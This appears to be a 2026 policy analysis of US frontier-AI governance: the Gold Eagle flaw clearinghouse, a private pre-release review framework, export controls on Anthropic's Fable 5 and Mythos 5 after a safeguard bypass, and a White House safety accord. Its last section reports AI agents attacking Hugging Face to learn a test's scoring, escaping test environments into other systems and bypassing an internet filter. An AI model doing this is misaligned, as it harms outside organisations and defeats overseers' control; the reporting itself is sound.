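Gold Eagle addresses a problem that Project Glasswing had made obvious, that models find flaws faster than people can confirm and fix them. Suppose 40 banks scan the same free software with similar models and all find the same flaw. Without coordination, the volunteers who maintain the software get 40 differently worded reports, along with others that turn out to be wrong. A clearinghouse can merge the 40, check that the flaw is real, rank it against others, and send the volunteers one report. It can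 also spare some banks from scanning software that others have already scanned.

At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to collect flaws from several industries, coordinate their validation and help distribute patches, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes.

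CISA answered the last of these in August, when it and the Treasury launched the software. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle receives reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases in VINCE, the platform the agency already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Gold Eagle is therefore a useful sorting stage for an existing system, but it doesn't produce patches, and participants have no duty to install them. The launch coverage included no count of the flaws Gold Eagle had helped to fix, which would be the best measure of its value.

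Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate to join. Ropes & Gray warns that a court could later order a participant to hand over what it told the clearinghouse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection against liability and antitrust claims, but National Law Review pointed out in July that Congress had authorised the Act's core protections only until 30 September, about 11 weeks after the launch.

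The Congressional Research Service raised two further problems. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and a federal system that holds information about many unpatched flaws, along with sensitive details about models, is an attractive target. An intruder could use its ranking of the most urgent flaws to decide what to attack first.

### GPT-5.6 before the rules were ready

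Officials began influencing releases before they finished the framework. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*, citing Axios, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick also discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve it before a wider release.

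About 20 customers got access at first, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Accounts differ on how they were chosen. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo described in Hadas Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Approval would let the government refuse a customer, but sharing participation could mean little more than sending officials a list.

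OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including the people who defend networks. OpenAI also said GPT-5.6 did not cross the company's own risk threshold and was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks.

Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The delay was much shorter than the 30 days in the order, and it had no published criteria, stated end date or clear decision-maker. OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic.

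### The framework that officials finished and kept private

The order's deadline for the framework was 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", but the White House wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with industry. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details.

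*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, drawing on a person familiar with the briefing and on other press reports. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. It reportedly covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national-security risk, but the person said that officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch instead of early versions, and officials from several parts of the administration will review them.

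The order's threshold concerns cyber capabilities alone and applies to any kind of model, whereas the framework, if the reports are right, covers national-security risks more broadly but leaves out open-weight models. Leaving them out may be partly realistic, because a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek wouldn't volunteer a model to the NSA, and officials can test an open-weight model after its release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so testing before release would help most with American open-weight models.

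During the review, submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the restriction would address a danger that most testing schemes miss, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. But the word could also mean government employees, in which case the restriction would only be a precaution against leaks.

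Smaller developers complain that they have to compete under rules they can't read. Open-weight companies told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. Others saw an advantage, because a company outside the framework faces fewer obstacles while catching up. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

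The complaint about missing information is stronger than the complaint about lost customers, for which there is no evidence so far. Open-source developers also had at least one ally in the meetings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia's staff took part, that the meetings covered open-source models, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of such models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. But Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so its interests differ from those of a small company that wants to know whether to submit its next model.

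The White House declined to tell Axios why it was keeping the framework secret, and the order doesn't require it to publish the framework. The most likely security argument is that details would help people misuse models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had earlier told CAISI to stop publishing partly because they were concerned about cyberattacks and biological weapons. As with CAISI's agreements, that is a good reason to withhold test details, but not terms such as who may apply or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

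Foreign governments also do not know how the framework will affect them. Axios could not establish whether any of them might qualify as trusted partners. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters for Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

Pressure from Congress had not changed the White House's position by the autumn. In *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, Ashley Gold (2026) described a new demand for answers on 6 October as part of a sustained push. A week later, Conner wrote that the framework was still unpublished.

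### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a review under the finished framework. Around the model's release in early September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed it beforehand, and he called the process productive. He said OpenAI didn't have to take part, "but we of course did it".

Astra was a natural candidate because it is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "critical" level for cyber capability under its own safety framework, which triggers stronger protections during development and before release. NDTV Profit's account of Altman's remarks doesn't mention whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long officials had it, which agencies tested it, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

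OpenAI also planned to give only a small group of testers the model's full cyber capabilities, according to a September 2026 Axios report, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This resembles the order's trusted-partner stage, and officials may have helped choose the group. But OpenAI's own policy would have called for strong limits on a model at the critical level anyway, and Anthropic had similarly restricted Mythos Preview before any order existed. The restriction is therefore weak evidence that the government's review affected the release.

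Officials reviewed GPT-5.6 and limited its release, but it shouldn't count as a second case because they cleared it in July, three weeks before the framework was complete. No other model seems to have been publicly confirmed as clearly as Astra, though a developer could go through the process without announcing it.

### The case for a voluntary scheme, and against this one

The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software and AI companies, welcomed the order as a "voluntary and phased approach" that would put critical infrastructure first, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). In the same article, George Ng of the technology company GGWP said the order seemed designed to let agencies see serious cyber risks earlier without an approval regime. A voluntary scheme can start quickly. Officials had this one ready in 60 days,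 whereas Congress had not passed a basic law on advanced AI in the three years since Altman testified in favour of one. It also spares a small testing staff from reviewing every model that a broad statute might cover.

The Congressional Research Service named three ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The biggest American companies have not declined. They went to the August meeting, including Meta, which had not publicly confirmed a testing agreement with CAISI. The apparent exclusion of open-weight models suggests that the criteria are too narrow. Outsiders cannot judge whether the review is long enough, because officials have not disclosed what they found in Astra or how long it took them.

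The service also mentioned a drawback for companies that do take part: agencies may ask more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results. A developer in a contract dispute with the Pentagon would have particular reason to worry about these questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the review's standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The director must consult other officials but doesn't have to follow their advice. The federation proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they take no money from the developers whose models they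 would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

This would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The centres depend on government contracts, many of them with the Pentagon, so they are more independent of OpenAI than of the NSA. The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, and a 30-day review leaves little time. Its other proposal is easier to adopt. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid, and would not need to reveal secrets about any model.

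Published criteria would also ease fears of favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagined officials secretly giving an advanced model to the Republican National Committee before an election and denying it to the Democratic one. Such a choice would be hard to defend given the order's stated purpose of protecting infrastructure, but the list of partners isn't public, so outsiders might not learn of it.

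Critics from both sides go further and call the scheme licensing under another name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic in June implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI could therefore hardly refuse the request about GPT-5.6. OpenAI's complaints about that request support this reading, since it would probably have refused a process it disliked so much if it had felt free to. Astra is more ambiguous, because a company that asks for compulsory reviews may well volunteer for one gladly. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily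 submit models*. The Decoder also suspected a commercial motive, because such reviews favour large, well-funded companies.

If developers can't realistically refuse, a statute might treat them better. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. It would also extend the review beyond cyber threats to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days for the review and could extend it by 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying a model, a far stronger power than any in Trump's order.

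Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors a rival bill, wants to put a civilian agency in charge, where the public can see and question its decisions. Gottheimer responds that testers outside the government lack the capacity and security clearances, though this objection applies more to private auditors than to a well-funded CAISI. His bill would at least set a deadline for the NSA's review, after which a company could deploy its model even if the review was unfinished. OpenAI had no such deadline while it waited for officials to clear GPT-5.6.

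## The June 2026 export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and made commitments about future releases. OpenAI also limited a model, GPT-5.6, two weeks after the order, but it did so at officials' request.

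### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. In the worst case, someone who got past them could use abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public in April.

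US officials knew the launch was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute among the testers who spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards beforehand. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company told the government about its plans several times and heard no objection. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, says the government approved the launch. The Axios and Reuters claims both come from people close to Anthropic.

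The testers had not found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks. But the British institute got partly past the launch version's safeguards within about two days, according to SC Media. It did not get the model to complete a long malicious task, and it called its results interim.

Security officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

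Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

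It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

According to Anthropic, an official called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a threat to national security. An administration official told Axios that the government had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

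### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

Commerce usually controls exports through a published list of products and technologies, and every company that wants to send a listed item to certain countries must apply for a licence. For cases the list doesn't cover, Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can send an "is informed" letter privately telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

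Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

The phrase "wherever located" extended the directive to foreign persons inside the United States, through a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule exists because people can take knowledge home with them. A "foreign person" is, broadly, an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States.

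The letter therefore covered a bank in London, a French researcher on a visa in Boston, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but it had no reliable way to tell the French researcher from an American colleague. Users at business customers were even harder to screen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many companies build models into tools that forward requests automatically, so a foreign employee may use a model without logging in to it.

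The letter didn't bar Americans from using the models, but criminal penalties were possible from the moment it arrived, so turning the models off for everyone was the safe way to comply. With several weeks to prepare, Anthropic might have checked customers' passports and restored access for those who qualified. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, noted that controls on foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, which would have worked against the government's own purpose.

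### Recklessness or a minor flaw

David Sacks published the administration's account that weekend. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, and that Dario Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration acted reluctantly against a company that "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said its response had damaged trust. The article also reports that officials had told Anthropic its launch would be the first test of the new executive order.

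A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that it was given no details of the problem on the first call. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. The source denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

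The accounts agree that officials wanted Fable 5 offline on Friday and that Anthropic withdrew it only after receiving the order. If the deadline was 90 minutes, Anthropic could hardly have fixed the model instead of withdrawing it, because it had to train a new filter to block the bypass. But the company could have suspended the model for a weekend while it examined the report. If officials would have accepted that, refusing was a serious misjudgement, however small the flaw was.

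Anthropic has the better evidence about the flaw itself. It said on 12 June that the bypass had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, all previously known. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledged that in one case the model had also produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. The company then gave the same work to other models. Less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, down to its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

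Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

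The comparison with other models shows that this bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out a more harmful bypass later. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national-security threats because they fell short of Mythos, so it was presumably concerned about the capabilities that the safeguards restricted. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* similarly argues that Fable could pose foreseeable national-security risks if its safeguards proved easy to break.

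To justify a shutdown on that ground, officials would have needed evidence that a serious bypass was likely, and they have published none. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion with the company.

Some observers suspected that the directive was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it and wrote that every passing day showed he had been right to remove Anthropic from "our building". Sacks denied any connection to the dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

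The second explanation fits the events better. The NSA wanted controls before Amazon reported anything, and a government that wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept them in place while the company prepared to list its shares. Still, officials might have given Anthropic longer than an afternoon if they had trusted it more.

Anthropic supported giving governments the power to stop a dangerous release. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that qualified third parties should test models and that governments should be able to block those that fail, with the testing mandatory. In its statement of 12 June, the company repeated that officials should have this power within a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that Commerce's action met none of these conditions.

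According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, responded that Amodei was reaping what he had sown with his "fear mongering". Anthropic had spent months telling Washington how dangerous such models could be, but that did not mean it had agreed to a shutdown like this one. It had asked for a licensing law with an independent assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, and the shutdown included neither.

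### Mythos 5 returns first

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. Herrera and Nolan reported in Fortune that the talks had reached an impasse by the next day, but by 18 June Politico was reporting work on a deal. Also on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal authority, his evidence and the criteria for ending the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

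On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 under the original order. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic give Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick could change the list "at any time".

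Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the model, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers and Fable 5 was open to the public. Once Commerce trusted an employer, its foreign staff could use Mythos 5, which suggests that officials restricted access by nationality less because they saw foreign users as a danger than because it gave them a legal way to control the model.

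### The settlement of 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter names three commitments by Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic's post of the same day is more detailed, and its promises roughly correspond to the letter's headings, though it isn't organized by them.

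| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | Related promises in Anthropic's post |
|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks proactively | Train a new classifier; monitor reports of bypasses around the clock; investigate serious ones quickly |
| Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give government testers early access to models and their safeguards; supply staff and computing power; work towards a voluntary industry standard |
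| Report malicious activity to the government | Notify agencies of significant bypasses and misuse; share threat reports before publication; join the clearinghouse for software flaws |

The new classifier targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming, but did not give a rate.

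The figure measures how well one known weakness was repaired, not the chance of stopping an attacker who tries something else. Anthropic says that probably no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak.

CAISI tested both Anthropic's old safeguards and its new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its results, so the public has only Anthropic's account, which does not give the number of attempts or the methods.

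If Anthropic has reported the verdict accurately, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because it seems to cover the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the department's capacity to assess such risks lay with CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Strong safeguards can still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model, and the department may have reconciled the verdict with Lutnick's action on those grounds, but it has not explained this publicly.

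Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. A shared scale might have let the two sides argue that Friday about the finding's score instead of the company's attitude, though it would not oblige the government to accept the score.

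Commerce can still reimpose a licence requirement after the settlement. In the letter's final paragraph, Lutnick reserved the right to do so "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter sets no criteria for this and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm represented a customer that sued over the order, so it is not neutral, but the clause it quotes would let Lutnick restore the controls if circumstances changed, even if Anthropic had kept every commitment.

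Anthropic's commitments are firmer than a pledge or a testing agreement. A company that breaks a pledge mostly risks embarrassment, but an official who thinks Anthropic has fallen short of these commitments can threaten its main product. The commitments are also so general that the official has great freedom to decide what counts as falling short.

### Did the law allow it?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

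The strongest objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

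The deemed-export theory has a similar gap, because it requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. Anthropic employees who handle the weights may well receive controlled technology, but ordinary users never see the weights.

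Commerce could reply that a determined user can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing. The Harvard essay answers by comparing this to older software, where an engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version. The regulations nevertheless exclude the compiled version from the rule on deemed exports.

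Rozenshtein offers a better defence. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answer if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. He calls the legal framework "facially plausible" for that reason. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves and did not specify any dangerous kind of answer. Under this theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

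The directive also applies to more countries than the provision behind it was written for. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But the provision concerns military intelligence in China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for requiring licences for Canadians. The firm knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person in the world.

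The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler told Congress in July that an "is informed" letter does not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get. That doesn't answer the members' question about the Act, even if it is true of such letters in general. He also denied that Amazon had caused the decision, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

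Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and added that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. No court ruled on these objections. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's authority. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again, and a developer that wants to test it would have to keep its model offline, or risk penalties, until a judge acts.

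### What "voluntary" means afterwards

Commerce complied with the text of Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary early-access scheme, because it acted under a different law. But it required a licence for a frontier model before the voluntary framework was ready, which showed other developers what the government could do without that framework.

Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose maker ignored the order's pathway. An official had told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. For the few companies whose models are that capable, coming forward is voluntary only in form, because declining carries a known risk of losing a product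 overnight. It is still voluntary for developers well below that level.

The administration can argue that it held this power in reserve and used it once, for 18 days, against what it saw as an urgent threat, and that a voluntary scheme works better when refusal has consequences. Many regulators do back cooperation with the threat of a penalty, but they usually publish their requirements, and a company can avoid the penalty by meeting them.

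Anthropic had no such assurance. It had let the government test Fable 5 before release and told it the release date in advance, but it still lost the model three days after launch. Its cooperation didn't prevent the order, though it may have helped Anthropic get the model back. Other developers could conclude that they should submit to a review and get the result in writing.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. It could also discourage companies from telling the government about flaws they find in other companies' products. Amazon's report to Anthropic led to a repair, but its report to the government led to a model it had invested in being taken off the market. Some Amazon employees joked that the company had "snitched".

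## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 because officials feared what hackers might do with it. That same summer, developers disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without any hacker directing them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company voluntarily promised to monitor its models and let outsiders check how well it does so, but the accord sets no penalty for breaking that promise.

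### The incidents and the pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while taking a test of hacking skill. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

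Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Meta has also disclosed an incident. In September, OpenAI said its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that OpenAI said the models accessed only public information and compromised nothing.

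Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Without a breakdown by severity, it is hard to tell how many were dangerous.

The companies slowed some of their work in response. OpenAI paused part of its model training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable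 models wherever they had access to tools. By 28 September, OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Dario Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic immediately committed to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to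 ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

### Four layers on one page

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Representatives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting that day, but neither company signed. Trump called the document "almost like a constitution" and said it was "morally binding".

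The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text, which has four "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and after release. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. The internal team and the auditor report to an independent committee of the board of directors, which must ensure that the company acts on their findings.

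Including training matters because the summer's incidents happened while companies were training and testing models. Under the August framework for pre-release review, companies would reportedly submit models that are nearly ready to launch, so government testers would see a model only after most of its chances to escape during training had passed.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, noted that the text only suggests companies "should" adopt the four layers. The signatories close more firmly, declaring that they are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. A regulator would probably rely on that sentence if it accused a company of breaking its commitment.

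### What the companies had already promised

Most of the accord repeats or extends earlier promises, including the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House.

| Term of the accord | Earlier promise or practice | What the accord adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Red-teaming under the 2023 commitments; the companies' own safety frameworks | An explicit promise to stop models from hacking outside systems, including during training |
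| Internal team | Safety teams at many developers | A duty to check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Outside red-teaming under the 2023 commitments; embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged in September 2026 | Outside assessment at all six companies |
| Independent board committee | None in the 2023 commitments | Directors who receive the auditors' reports |
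| Regular meetings on standards | Information-sharing under the 2023 commitments | Joint work on safety standards and best practices |

The accord adds more to xAI's commitments than to those of the other five companies, because xAI is the only one not among the 16 that FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* lists as signatories of the 2023 commitments. It adds the least for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had pledged outside evaluation 17 days earlier or soon after. An auditor who visited once a year could satisfy the accord, though an evaluator embedded in the company might see a problem as it develops.

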